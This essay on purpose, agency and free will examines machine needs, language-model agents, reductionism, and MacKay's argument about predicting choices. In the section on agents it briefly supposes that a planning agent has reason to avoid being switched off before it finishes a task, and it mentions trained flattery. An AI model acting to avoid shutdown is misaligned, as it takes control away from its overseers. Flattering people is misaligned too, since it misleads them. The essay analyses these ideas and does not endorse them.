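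Some of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that a system can be modelled by computation with the claim that it is computing. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) separate the two in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* Watt's governor has an exact mathematical model, but it doesn't compute anything. The paper also observes that every proof of undecidability in physics concerns an idealised model with some infinity in it, so nobody has shown that anything in nature is uncomputable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suspect that life and cognition may not fit within computation, but they present this as an open question. *Biological agency* is harsher about the wider movement to treat organisms as agents. It argues that current biology doesn't support the idea that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain organisms' agency, and that the idea is unsound. The biologist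 Michael Levin, more sympathetically, argues in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that formal models don't fully describe machines either. A gap between an organism and its model therefore can't be what sets organisms apart.

### Machines with something to lose

If needs are what matter, engineers could try to build them in. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in their 2019 paper "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines". Most robots have hard bodies that protect them from the world. Man and Damasio suggested soft bodies that could tear or overheat, with sensors throughout and a controller whose first task is to keep the body within the limits it needs to keep working. Objects would then be good or bad for the robot, depending on what they did to it.

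Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained a neural network to recognise images of handwritten digits or clothing, and made its responses raise or lower the rate at which its own artificial neurons learned, so misclassifying an image could damage its ability to learn. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which image, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

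That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the networks had needs in Jonas's sense. The experimenters decided which images would help and which would harm, and could have reversed this by editing the program. The networks also didn't build or repair the chips they ran on. A soft robot that mended its own skin would come closer to having such needs.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that such a robot is possible, arguing that no sum or arrangement of mechanisms amounts to the closure found in organisms. Its case against simulations is reasonable, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a robot with a body that can fail isn't a simulation. And a cell is itself an arrangement of molecules, so at least one arrangement achieves this closure, unless cells contain something besides matter, which Rosen's followers deny. How far engineers can get is an open question. López-Díaz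 and Gershenson note that biologists still can't build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

### Whose goal is the agent's goal?

Much of the recent argument concerns language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools. An agent asked to book a train ticket will search, compare prices and try another site if the first is down. It passes many of the behavioural tests for having a goal. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that such tests aren't enough, because agency also depends on how a system's capacities are organised and sustained over time.

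Most writers who start from biology say a machine's goal isn't its own. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency, and they attribute any agency machines seem to show to the people who made them. *Genealogies of organizational closure* gives a similar reason: outsiders set a language model's objectives, training and constraints.

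If this is an argument about origins, it proves too much, because people also get their goals from genes, parents and advertisements. A woman whose mother made her learn the piano may now play entirely for herself. She keeps the goal going, practising because she wants to, and would resist if someone tried to stop her. The agent's goal of buying a ticket lasts only as long as the instruction, and the next user replaces it. Its trained habits, such as a tendency to flatter, are better candidates for purposes of its own, because they persist through every change of instruction and can arise without anyone intending them.

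An agent might also act to keep itself running, which can look like need. It can't book the ticket if it is switched off first, so a good planner has a reason to avoid being switched off. But that reason comes from the task and ends once the agent has booked the ticket, whereas a cat that has caught its mouse still has to stay alive. A company can also stop a model, keep its weights on a disk for a year and start it again without loss.

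*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the most detailed test, which has three enactive conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, act by its own norms, and be the main source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Language models fail the first condition because their own activity doesn't produce them, and the second because they don't generate their own norms. They only partly meet the third because they mostly act only when prompted.

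But *Transforming Agency* also allows that agency can rest on something other than metabolism. Much of what people care about has little to do with staying alive, and a person is partly a network of habits that sustains itself as the person acts on them. On this view, a machine could have agency without a metabolism, but it would need habits that its own activity sustained and that it would lose if it stopped acting. An AI agent that writes notes for itself, reads them the next day and acts on them has a weak version of this, although it will work just as competently if its operator deletes the notes.

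## Does a complete physical account make talk of purpose unnecessary?

Even if an animal or a machine has a purpose of its own, the purpose may not cause anything. An arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because of nerve impulses, and the impulses come from earlier states of the brain and senses. If these causes are enough to produce the movement, then the purpose seems to be either one of them under another name or something that has no effect.

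### The man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, gave the best-known early version of this argument. He imagined a finished neurophysiology that explains every bodily movement except those caused by a push or pull from outside. Its laws all have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", with no reference to wants or intentions. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. If the theory were true, Malcolm argued, the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way without wanting his hat, so his wanting it would not be a cause of the climb.

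Malcolm rejected the natural reply that the neural explanation is simply more basic. Physiologists might find that people who go without food for long enough get hungry only because their cells are starved, but he denied that purposes could depend on neural laws in this way. Suppose a man wants his hat, believes he has to climb to get it, and has nothing to hold him back, such as a fear of heights or a suspicion that someone will take the ladder away. If he still doesn't climb, we conclude that he didn't really want the hat. Malcolm thought this was part of what "want" means, so no law of nature could underlie it and no experiment could refute it, although a neurophysiologist could discover that it applies to nobody.

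This shows less than Malcolm thought. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, but there may still be a complicated explanation of why Fred is a bachelor. In the same way, whether this man wants his hat at noon is an ordinary fact that could depend on his brain, whatever "want" means.

The main step in the argument is also faulty. Closing a thermostat's contact is enough to start the heater, but it doesn't follow that the heater would have started in a warm room, because the contact would then have been open. Likewise, the man's neural state may have been enough to send him up the ladder, but if he hadn't wanted his hat, he would probably have been in a different neural state.

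Malcolm considered and rejected three ways his opponents could tie the intention to the brain. If the intention is identical with a brain process, it should make sense to look for its location, and he thought it didn't. If the brain produces both the intention and the movement, with no link between the two, people might always do the opposite of what they intend, which he found absurd. If the intention just consists of the preparations and the climb, it is hard to account for a man who intends to climb but stops because he fears looking ridiculous. These are serious difficulties for theories of what an intention is. But blocking Malcolm's conclusion requires only the weaker assumption that the intention wouldn't have been missing if the brain had been exactly the same.

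Malcolm concluded from his argument that if mechanism is true, nobody can state that it is, because stating something is an intentional act. He compared this with "I am unconscious", which a speaker can't sensibly say but someone else can say about them. By contrast, nobody could consistently assert mechanism, though he allowed that there might have been a world in which it was true. The paradox arises only if neural explanations exclude intentions, and in a postscript Malcolm wrote of this step, "I do not believe I have really proved this to be impossible."

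In *How is mechanism conceivable?* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor, whose work Malcolm had drawn on, asked whether a neurophysiological account has to be mechanist. Malcolm's imaginary theory leaves out goals because he stipulated that it should, but a real theory of how the brain steers a hand might well include feedback and reference values.

### Kim's version

Jaegwon Kim returned to Malcolm's problem in 1989 and developed an argument that doesn't depend on what "want" means. Call the man's intention M, the brain state that underlies it P, and the climb B. Kim's argument then needs three premises:

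1. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so P is enough for B.
2. M is not the same thing as P.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, apart from rare coincidences, such as two gunmen shooting a man through the heart at the same moment.

It follows that M doesn't cause B. Kim thought this was a reason to give up the second premise, at least for beliefs and intentions. If having an intention is just having an inner state that does a certain job, such as getting a man up a ladder when he has lost his hat, then in this man the intention is P and causes whatever P causes. In a robot, the state of a circuit might do the same job, and the intention would be that state. Kim thought that the felt quality of pain or of seeing red couldn't be defined by the job it does, and he was prepared to accept that it causes nothing.

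Critics replied that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out biological and chemical causes, since physics covers whatever cells and molecules do. Kim answered that a large object has causal powers that none of its particles has. A two-kilogram stone can break a window that no single atom could break, and nobody thinks the stone's weight competes with the weights of its atoms. This is a fair answer for stones, but it raises the question of why an intention couldn't have causal powers in the same way.

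### What the laws leave open

Polanyi (1968), in *Life's Irreducible Structure*, accepted that every part of a machine obeys physics and chemistry but denied that they account for the machine. Its design restricts what the laws can do inside it. Physicists call such restrictions boundary conditions, and the laws don't supply them. Polanyi's example was Galileo's experiments with balls on a slope. A solid ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at

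$$a = \tfrac{5}{7}\,g\sin\theta$$

which is about 3.5 metres per second squared on a slope of 30 degrees. Mechanics gives the acceleration for every angle, but Galileo chose the angle.

Polanyi found the same openness in DNA. Chemistry allows any of the four bases at each place with roughly equal ease, so each place can carry two bits. If one base bound so strongly that it filled 97% of the places and the others filled 1% each, a place would carry only about 0.24 bits. A crystal carries almost none, because the forces between its atoms fix its pattern. So a gene can hold information only because chemistry doesn't determine the sequence of its bases.

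Polanyi then arranged such levels in a hierarchy. The rules of phonetics leave open which sounds make words, a vocabulary leaves open how words make sentences, and grammar leaves open what the sentences say. In living things, muscle action leaves room for instinct, instinct for intelligence, and intelligence for responsible choice. He concluded that the mind harnesses the nervous system and depends on it, but that the nervous system doesn't determine the mind.

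Ernest Nagel had already answered Polanyi in December 1967, in the panel discussion that Holton, Polanyi and colleagues published as *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* Polanyi told the panel that nobody can derive the constants of integration from a differential equation. Nagel agreed, but pointed out that by this standard physics can't explain anything physical either. A river's flow depends on its banks as well as on hydrodynamics, and physics and chemistry can explain the banks too. Polanyi conceded that the atmosphere also contains systems that are irreducible in his sense, and said that living things differ in having vastly more information per cubic centimetre, which makes the difference one of amount. The biologist Barry Commoner, who agreed with Polanyi that life goes beyond chemistry, objected that the order of bases in one DNA molecule can come from chemical forces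 in another.

Nagel was right. Polanyi shows that the laws alone don't determine a machine, but Malcolm and Kim don't assume that they do. They start from the laws together with the state of the brain, including its structure. Polanyi's conclusion about the mind doesn't follow either, because once Galileo has set the angle, the ball's motion is fully determined.

He did notice that a machine's materials still obey the same physical laws after it breaks, so those laws don't distinguish a broken machine from a working one, just as they don't distinguish a thermostat's false signal from a true one. Nagel's reply doesn't address this point.

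The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee spent decades on the question of how a molecule can be a message. The laws of motion hold everywhere and describe change over time, whereas a gene's meaning depends on the cell that reads it and on the order of the bases, not on how fast they are read. The three bases GGC stand for the amino acid glycine because certain enzymes attach glycine to the carrier molecule that fits those bases. With other enzymes, GGC could stand for something else, and biologists have engineered bacteria that read some three-base sequences differently.

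Pattee saw the same pattern in physics. To predict anything, a physicist has to measure the starting conditions. The measuring instrument obeys physical laws, but if she describes it only by those laws, it becomes part of a larger system whose starting conditions she would then have to measure. At some point she has to treat one thing as the system and another as the record of it. Pattee called this division the epistemic cut, and thought that cells had made it long before physicists did. This is a good reason to use two vocabularies, even in physics, but it doesn't answer Kim, because needing a second description isn't evidence of a second cause.

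### The square peg

In 1973 Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a square one an inch on each side and a round one an inch across. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. This explains the result whether the peg is wood or steel. In principle, someone could instead calculate the motions of all the particles in the peg and the board and deduce that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam held that the deduction wouldn't explain why, because it would bury the few relevant facts in irrelevant detail.

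Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, answered that reduction requires only the deduction. On this view, Putnam has shown that some explanations are unrevealing, which a reductionist can accept. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, compared the explanation in terms of particles with the suggestion that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green. Unlike the colour, the particles are relevant, and an explanation that includes too much is still an explanation. If different cigarettes contained different carcinogens, finding out which was in one smoker's cigarettes would still help to explain her cancer.

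Putnam didn't mind if people called the particle account a terrible explanation rather than no explanation. He thought the account based on shape was objectively better because it was more general. Sober replied that scientists also look for laws about small things, so generality is only one of their aims.

The peg's shape follows from the positions of its particles and the forces between them. Putnam's argument still partly holds, because whether the peg fits depends on its shape, and another arrangement of particles with the same shape and rigidity would give the same result. But shape and rigidity are physical properties, so the example shows only that one physical explanation can be better than another. It supports explanations that cite purposes only if an intention is related to the brain as the peg's shape is related to its particles.

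### One event, two descriptions

Donald Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970) begins with three claims that look inconsistent. Mental events sometimes cause physical ones, as when the man decides to fetch his hat and puts his foot on the ladder. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers both. But no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones.

Davidson reconciled them by pointing out that laws apply to events only under some description. A strict law must cover the decision and the step. That law can't be stated in mental terms, so it has to be stated in physical ones. The decision therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because it holds that no laws link the mental and physical vocabularies.

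He denied such laws because we interpret a person's wants and beliefs together, so that they make sense as a whole. If we learn that the man took the hat for an injured bird, we change our account of what he wanted, and perhaps of much else he did that morning. Such rethinking could upset any link between an instrument reading and a particular want. This makes strict laws unlikely, though it leaves room for rough generalisations. Ian Hacking, reviewing Putnam's *Representation and Reality* for the London Review of Books, described a similar view, in which two people can share a belief and each person's belief is identical to a brain state, but the two brain states are of different types.

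Critics asked which features of the decision made it have the effects it did. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske noted that when a soprano's singing shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness matter but the meaning of the words doesn't. If only physical features figure in strict laws, then it seems that the decision moved the man's legs because of its physical features, and that its being a decision to fetch a hat mattered no more than the meaning of the soprano's words. Davidson answered in 1993 that events are causes however we describe them, and that a mental difference always involves a physical one. On this view the decision is still a cause of the climb, but that leaves unexplained why it mattered that he decided to fetch his hat and not, say, to go indoors.

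### Ink and algebra

The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay thought it was a mistake to treat physical and purposive explanations as rivals. MacKay (1953), in *From Mechanism to Mind*, compared them to two descriptions of an algebra problem on a page. One can describe what is there completely as ink or completely as algebra, and the description of the ink has no gap for the algebra to fill. Similarly, an account of nerve impulses doesn't need a gap for a decision to fill. In the discussion published by Holton and colleagues, John Platt, who was on the panel with Polanyi, recalled another of MacKay's examples, in which a physicist can explain the current and the glowing gas in a neon sign without realising that it reads "Joe's Bar and Grill".

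MacKay called such descriptions complementary. He objected to the phrase "nothing but", as in "the mind is nothing but a mechanism". Even if a physical account includes every physical event, another account may also be true.

After the lecture, an audience member named Curling asked how to decide between complementary descriptions, and whether they are all equally true. The chairman, Charles Coulson, had compared them to views of Ben Nevis, which is all rock buttresses from the north and smooth and grassy from the south. But each view of the mountain is partial, and a surveyor with a good map can work out both, whereas MacKay's two accounts were each supposed to be complete. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) traces a 1956–57 dispute in which a critic named Alexander argued that MacKay's complementary descriptions must also be alternatives.

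Calling two accounts "complementary" can be a polite way to avoid comparing them. A horoscope and a medical chart may describe the same woman, but that doesn't make them complementary, because nothing links what one says to what the other says. The ink and the algebra of a written equation are linked. Changing x + 2 = 5 into x + 3 = 5 requires changing the ink, although the equation can be copied in another colour without changing the algebra.

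MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, described a link of this kind as a working assumption of brain science. For every fact in a person's "I-story", such as seeing a sheet of paper, something is true in the "brain-story" that wouldn't be true otherwise, though several neural states may go with the same experience. This is a substantive claim, because it would be false if a person could have two different experiences while their nervous system was in exactly the same state.

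The neon sign shows that the link may depend on more than the object. In a town where nobody reads English or has heard of Joe, the same wiring would mean nothing to anyone. A physical account that captured the message would have to include the street and the people in it.

MacKay also thought it an error to say that a decision causes a movement in the same sense that one physical event causes another. If he is right, Kim's argument doesn't apply, because the intention and the brain state were never rival causes. But suppose a neighbour shouts up to the man on the roof that the hat there isn't the man's, and he comes down. The neighbour has changed the man's movements by changing his mind. That looks very much like causation, and MacKay's account leaves us without a plain word for it.

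### What makes the difference

A more recent reply keeps the causation but depends on an account of what causation is. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), explained causation in terms of what would change if someone intervened. Christian List and Peter Menzies used a related idea against Kim's argument in 2009. In their terms, C makes the difference to E if E would occur given C and would not occur without it.

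Suppose that any of a thousand slightly different brain states would have amounted to intending to fetch the hat, and would have sent the man up the ladder. He was in one of them. If he hadn't been in that exact state, he would most likely have been in one of the others and climbed anyway. If he hadn't had the intention, he would have stayed on the ground. So whether he climbed depended on his intention, not on which of the thousand states he was in.

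Whether a complete physical account makes talk of purpose unnecessary depends on what one is trying to explain. Suppose a scanner lights a lamp only when the man's brain is in state 417. Whether the lamp lights depends on his exact brain state rather than his intention, because most of the brain states in which he could have that intention would leave the lamp dark. The same may be true of the precise angle of his foot on the third rung. Malcolm's claim that the man would have moved "in exactly this way" without his intention is therefore partly right. The intention may not explain the exact way he moved, but it does explain why he was on the ladder.

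The example assumes that all thousand states lead to climbing. Whether real brains work this way is an empirical question, but the assumption is plausible for ordinary actions because neurons fire somewhat differently each time a person repeats an action.

Sober's discussion of the peg contains a warning about such tests. We can't ask what would have happened if the peg had had a different shape while every particle stayed where it was, because that is impossible. On a standard logic of "what if" statements, "it would still have behaved the same way" and "it wouldn't have" are both true, simply because the supposition is impossible. So when we imagine the man without his intention, we have to imagine his brain being different too.

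Kim would have said that in that case the brain causes the action, because he took causing to mean producing, and knowing what made the difference doesn't by itself tell us what produced the effect. A physicist could also list the thousand states and correctly say that being in one of them made the difference. This suggests that in this man the intention is that large category of physical states. If so, the purpose is a physical cause, but we would still need to talk of the purpose. The thousand states may have little in common except what they get him to do, and without the idea of fetching a hat nobody would have had a reason to list them together.

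### Action first

All these replies take the physical world as given and try to find a place in it for purposes. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin turned this round. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Action*, he rewrites Arthur Schopenhauer's formula that the world is will and representation as

$$\text{the perceivable world} = \text{action} + \text{representation}$$

and gives action priority. Whether an action took place is a definite fact, whereas different observers may represent it differently, and representing is itself a kind of action. Physical objects as we know them belong to our representations. Every action is a free choice by some agent, and an "event" is just an action whose agent we ignore. On this view physics can't make purposes idle, because physics is something that agents do.

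The cost becomes clear with radioactive decay. Turchin suggests that an agent exists for the sole purpose of making an atom decay, and chooses at each moment whether to do so. He says that this immediately explains the exponential law of decay. But it does so only if the odds of choosing decay never change. An atom of carbon-14 has about one chance in 8,300 of decaying in any year, however old it is. If λ is the chance per unit of time and N the number of atoms left, then

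$$\frac{dN}{dt} = -\lambda N, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the agent appears nowhere in the derivation. It never learns or hesitates, and every other carbon-14 atom has an agent with identical habits. Calling this a choice makes the word so thin that it no longer distinguishes the man on the ladder from the carbon in his bones. Turchin would also have to explain why so many free agents conserve energy.

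### Four meanings of "captured by physics"

People who say that physics captures purpose may mean that purposive things are made of physical parts. Polanyi and Kim agreed on that much for machines and living bodies. This claim rules out a vital fluid but little else, since a poem on a page is also made of ink.

People who call a physical account complete may mean that the physical facts determine a system's purposes, so that a perfect physical copy would have the same ones. Davidson accepted this for the mind and Polanyi denied it. Whether the copy would have the same purposes may depend on how much is copied. Lugg cites the philosopher of biology David Hull's suggestion that the same molecular mechanism can produce different traits, and replies that a reductionist can widen what counts as the mechanism. If a thermostat's goal depends on why somebody built it, the physical facts that determine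 the goal must include the thermostat's past.

A stronger claim is that someone could derive purposes from physics. Nagel told the panel that the derivation would need boundary conditions as well as laws, and definitions for any terms that physics lacks. It needn't be exact. As Lugg points out, Newton's laws yield only an approximation to Kepler's laws, and only if one adds that the Sun is much heavier than the planets and that they are far apart. Kepler's rule for the length of a planet's year ignores the planet's own mass and so makes Jupiter's twelve-year orbit about two days too long, yet the derivation of Kepler's laws from Newton's is still considered a successful reduction. It would be unfair to demand more exactness of psychology. But deriving purposes would require a sentence such as "being in one of these thousand states counts as wanting the hat", and if Davidson is right, no such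 sentence is strictly true.

Finally, they may mean that physics explains the purposive act. Someone with a complete physical record of the street that morning might be able to deduce that the man would be on the roof at four minutes past twelve. To learn that he would have gone to the neighbour's roof if the wind had turned, that person would have to repeat the calculation with a different wind. The results for many such cases would contain what Dennett called a real pattern, which we can describe briefly by saying that the man wants his hat.

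## Can a system governed by physical law choose freely?

If someone could have deduced at dawn that the man would climb the ladder at noon, it is hard to see how the climb was up to him, even if his wish for his hat was one of its causes. If physics did not determine whether he would climb, the climb seems no more up to him, because then nothing about him determined it either.

### Determined or random

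Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. *Popper and Free Will* (Frederick, 2010) explains that this seems to exclude freedom because our actions would follow from those laws and the state of the world before we were born, neither of which we chose. Compatibilists think free choice can exist in such a world. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, for example, held that an act is free if it comes from the agent's own wants. On this view, the man on the ladder climbed freely because he wanted his hat, but a sleepwalker would not have. Kant called this approach a "wretched subterfuge" that left people with the freedom of a turnspit, which turns meat over a fire once someone has wound it up.

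Incompatibilists require more of a free agent, and many say the agent must be able to act differently while everything up to that moment stays the same. Suppose the man's brain just before noon would lead him to climb in seven cases out of ten and to walk home in the other three. His wish for the hat is equally strong in all ten, so nothing he wanted or thought explains why he climbs in some cases and not in others. The philosopher R. E. Hobart compared an uncaused act of will to a man's legs suddenly carrying him somewhere he didn't want to go. Bertrand Russell argued that if other people's actions had no causes, we could never influence them. It would then be pointless for the neighbour to shout that the hat was someone else's.

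### Schrödinger's cigarette

In the 1920s physicists found that their best theory of atoms gave only probabilities. The astronomer Arthur Eddington concluded from this in 1928 that physics was "no longer pledged to a scheme of deterministic law" and so no longer conflicted with free will (quoted in Proudfoot, 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*).

An atom is too small to move an arm, so something has to amplify its effect. In an unpublished note, probably from about 1932, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that the will acts on atoms in a small part of the brain and that the rest of the body amplifies the result. The American physicist Arthur Compton designed an apparatus to illustrate this kind of amplification, in which a single quantum jump would either set off an explosion or destroy the relay needed for one.

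Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, called the hope an illusion in *Indeterminism and Free Will* (1936). Suppose, he wrote, that quantum chance governs whether he smokes a cigarette before breakfast, and that the theory gives odds of 30 to 70. If he resolved not to smoke and kept to it for a hundred mornings, he would have done something with a probability of

$$0.7^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-16}$$

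so his firmness would in effect have overruled a law of nature. If he couldn't do that, he would smoke on about thirty mornings whatever he resolved, and it would be odd for him to feel responsible.

A defender of Eddington can reply that a resolution changes the brain and therefore the odds, perhaps to 1 in 100. That answers the first half of the argument, but the resolution itself either followed from Schrödinger's earlier state or didn't, so the same dilemma applies to it.

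Schrödinger also doubted that we have the open alternatives that people wanted quantum theory to allow. In his example, a guest at a dull formal dinner might feel like jumping on the table and trampling the glasses, and may seem able to, but really cannot. He concluded that the only possible act is the one that actually follows.

### Turing's roulette wheel

Turing returned to the question as an engineering problem in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951. He argued that a computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour is in principle calculable. If the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that Eddington's physics might mean that the brain is not such a machine. He also saw that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a program completely determines what its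 computer does.

Turing saw two possibilities. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or we may really have free will although nothing in our behaviour shows it. In the second case, a machine that behaves exactly as we do is a sham. Turing didn't know how anyone could decide between the two, but in either case the machine has to look as if it has free will. To achieve this, he suggested connecting it to something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium.

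Even this wasn't necessary, he said, because it is easy to design machines that seem random to anyone who doesn't know how they work. For example, a program can multiply its last number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and print the remainder. Starting from 7, it prints 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. Someone who didn't know the rule would struggle to guess the next number, but anyone who knew it could calculate that it is 14.

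Turing didn't think a random element gave a machine freedom. According to Proudfoot, he had noted in 1950 that people sometimes describe a computer with such an element as having free will, but added that he wouldn't use the phrase himself. He was more interested in Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, couldn't originate anything. Turing replied that we can give a machine orders without knowing what the results will be, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination. If the result was interesting and unexpected, he was inclined to say the machine had originated it.

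Proudfoot builds a theory of free will on this remark. On this theory, a machine acts freely if it appears to the right sort of observer to be the origin of what it does, just as something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Turing wanted a machine's teacher to know little about its inner workings, so the right observer is someone who also knows little about them. But if the teacher read the program, the machine's behaviour might become obvious to them even though the machine hadn't changed. Proudfoot can answer that the teacher is no longer the right observer. However, looking more closely at something usually helps people judge its colour, so Proudfoot would have to explain why studying a machine makes them worse at judging whether it acts freely.

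### Between clouds and clocks

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that randomness, real or apparent, was the wrong way to explain free choice. In his 1965 lecture "Of Clouds and Clocks", clocks stand for regular, predictable systems and clouds for disorderly ones. In a passage that Information Philosopher reprints, Popper compares Compton's amplifier to people who toss a penny because they can't decide. He allows that this model may fit a pilot's snap decision in an emergency. But he thought rational behaviour needs something between perfect clouds and perfect clocks, and that it was absurd of Hume and the philosopher Moritz Schlick to deny that anything could lie between chance and necessity.

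Compton himself had raised a better problem. *Freedom And Plastic Control* (1972) recounts that he told an audience in New Haven that his work had taken him to the Rocky Mountains and Italy after he agreed to the date. His arrival on that date was extremely improbable as a physical event, yet everyone had counted on it. Popper wanted to know how something as abstract as an agreement can move a body across an ocean.

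His answer was "plastic control", in which an aim, a theory or a standard favours some actions and excludes others without forcing any. His model was a soap bubble, in which the film keeps the air from dispersing and the air keeps the film from collapsing into a drop, though neither is rigid. In the same way, the rules of music guide a composer, but the composer sometimes defies them.

Frederick objects that the freedom in this account is still chance. Suppose Compton's promise raises the probability that he will turn up from almost nothing to 95%. The promise explains why he will very likely come, but in the other 5% of cases he makes the same promise, thinks it over in the same way and stays in Italy. The control comes from the promise, while what Popper calls freedom is what the promise leaves to chance.

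I think the objection defeats Popper's theory of freedom but not much of his account of control. Popper later suggested that chance might generate possibilities from which the agent selects. A program can do this by proposing moves at random and keeping the first that passes a fixed test. Popper wouldn't have called that free, because the test determines the selection, but this selection makes the result sensible.

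MacKay described a similar role for chance in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* Someone choosing a career can't consider every relevant fact, and physical chance may affect which facts come to mind. This might make people more original, but it wouldn't make them feel more in control. He also didn't think a choice gained anything from having no firm connection with the brain that had just weighed the reasons.

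### Porridge or prunes

MacKay argued instead that a choice can be open to the person making it even if the brain works as mechanically as a clock. According to Coghill's *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (2023), MacKay came across the idea in about 1952 while imagining inspecting one's own brain. He presented it to the Ratio Club, a group of British scientists that included Turing, and in a 1960 paper he called it the logical indeterminacy of a free choice.

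MacKay's example is a choice between porridge and prunes for breakfast. The argument goes as follows:

1. Just before breakfast, a scientist records the complete state of a woman's brain. Call it B. It includes the physical basis of everything she believes.
2. Suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic. From B and the laws, the scientist deduces that she will choose porridge. If he keeps quiet, he will be right.
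3. In state B she doesn't yet believe his prediction. If she comes to believe it, her brain is no longer in state B.
4. The deduction started from B, so it doesn't cover a woman who believes its conclusion.
5. The scientist can try to allow for the effect of telling her, and may find a prediction that will come true if she believes it. But that prediction assumes a brain that believes it. If she disbelieved it, her brain would be in a different state again, and she wouldn't have to be wrong.

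In MacKay's usage, a prediction has an unconditional claim to a person's assent only if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. He held that no prediction of her choice meets both conditions before she chooses. But once a sneeze has gone far enough, a prediction that she will sneeze is right whether or not she believes it. MacKay took this to be the difference between voluntary and involuntary acts, and it doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic.

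### A program that prints the opposite

A very short program can take the woman's place. It reads a prediction of its own output, p, which is either 0 or 1, and prints 1 − p. A correct prediction would have to satisfy

$$p = 1 - p$$

and neither 0 nor 1 does. A programmer who sees someone about to type in a 0 can still write "1" on a slip of paper and be right, provided that nobody types in what is on the slip.

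A scientist who allows for the effect of his own prediction doesn't always need the endless further corrections that MacKay thought necessary. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an election forecast that takes its own influence into account. If a published forecast of x gives a candidate an actual share of 0.6 − 0.2x, then a forecast of 0.5 comes true. No such forecast exists for the program, because it can only jump between 0 and 1.

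The program could instead store a belief about its output and print whatever it has stored. If it believes the prediction "1", it stores a 1 and prints a 1, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. MacKay would say that the prediction still has no unconditional claim to the program's belief, because if the program had disbelieved it and stored a 0, it would have printed a 0 and also been right.

In 1978 the philosopher William Hasker objected to this step, arguing that a prediction can take into account that the person will believe it. If the program always stores what it reads, then on reading a 1 it will store and print a 1, and the outcome is no more open than a reflex. MacKay replied that disbelief would still have made the prediction false. That is true, but in a deterministic world the program was never going to disbelieve it. Coghill agrees that such cases count against MacKay, and distinguishes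 what people would be right to believe from what they are able to believe. He never has beans with a hotel breakfast, so if a scientist told him that he was about to order the full English without them, he would believe it and be right.

The bean example also shows a gap between the third step and the fourth. Hearing a prediction changes the brain, but it may not change the choice. If many slightly different brain states would all lead the man to climb the ladder for his hat, hearing the prediction may move him from one of those states to another and leave the prediction correct. He would then be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it, so by MacKay's test the climb would be involuntary, even though it is exactly what he wants to do. The test works for people who are wavering or contrary but works badly for people who are sure of what they want.

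### What she must accept and what can happen

People who worry about determinism are concerned with what can happen, but even where the test works, it concerns only what the woman has to accept. MacKay conceded most of this. In a passage Coghill quotes, he says that a chooser who thought he could prove the observers' secret expectations wrong would be deluding himself.

A prediction can be true even though the person it concerns can't correctly believe it, because believing it would make it false. Suppose a scientist tells a woman, "You will not believe what I am now telling you." If she doesn't believe him, he is right, and everyone else in the room can know it. Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, calls the truth of such a prediction indeterminate, but it is true if she doesn't believe it. So her future may be settled even when she isn't obliged to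 believe a prediction about it.

Coghill finds another mistake in the word "inevitable". Write □ for "necessarily", and let A be the choice of porridge. Determinism says

$$\Box(B \supset A)$$

which means that, necessarily, if her brain is in state B, she chooses porridge. It doesn't say B ⊃ □A, that if her brain is in state B, the choice of porridge is itself necessary. The first statement has a claim on everyone's assent, including hers. She can cheerfully agree that she would have had porridge if the scientist had said nothing. Put like this, she and the scientist are less different than MacKay supposed. Coghill believes that a version of the argument in terms of possible worlds can still reach MacKay's conclusion.

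MacKay's result also holds for very simple machines. A one-line program can print the opposite of whatever it is told it will print, and no prediction of its output has a claim to its assent. A language model's input also changes if someone pastes a forecast of its answer into the prompt. MacKay credited the basic point to a 1950 paper by Popper on the limits of machines that make predictions. He could reply that only something with beliefs can assent to anything, which excludes the one-line program. But then having beliefs distinguishes a chooser, and the logic of prediction adds little.

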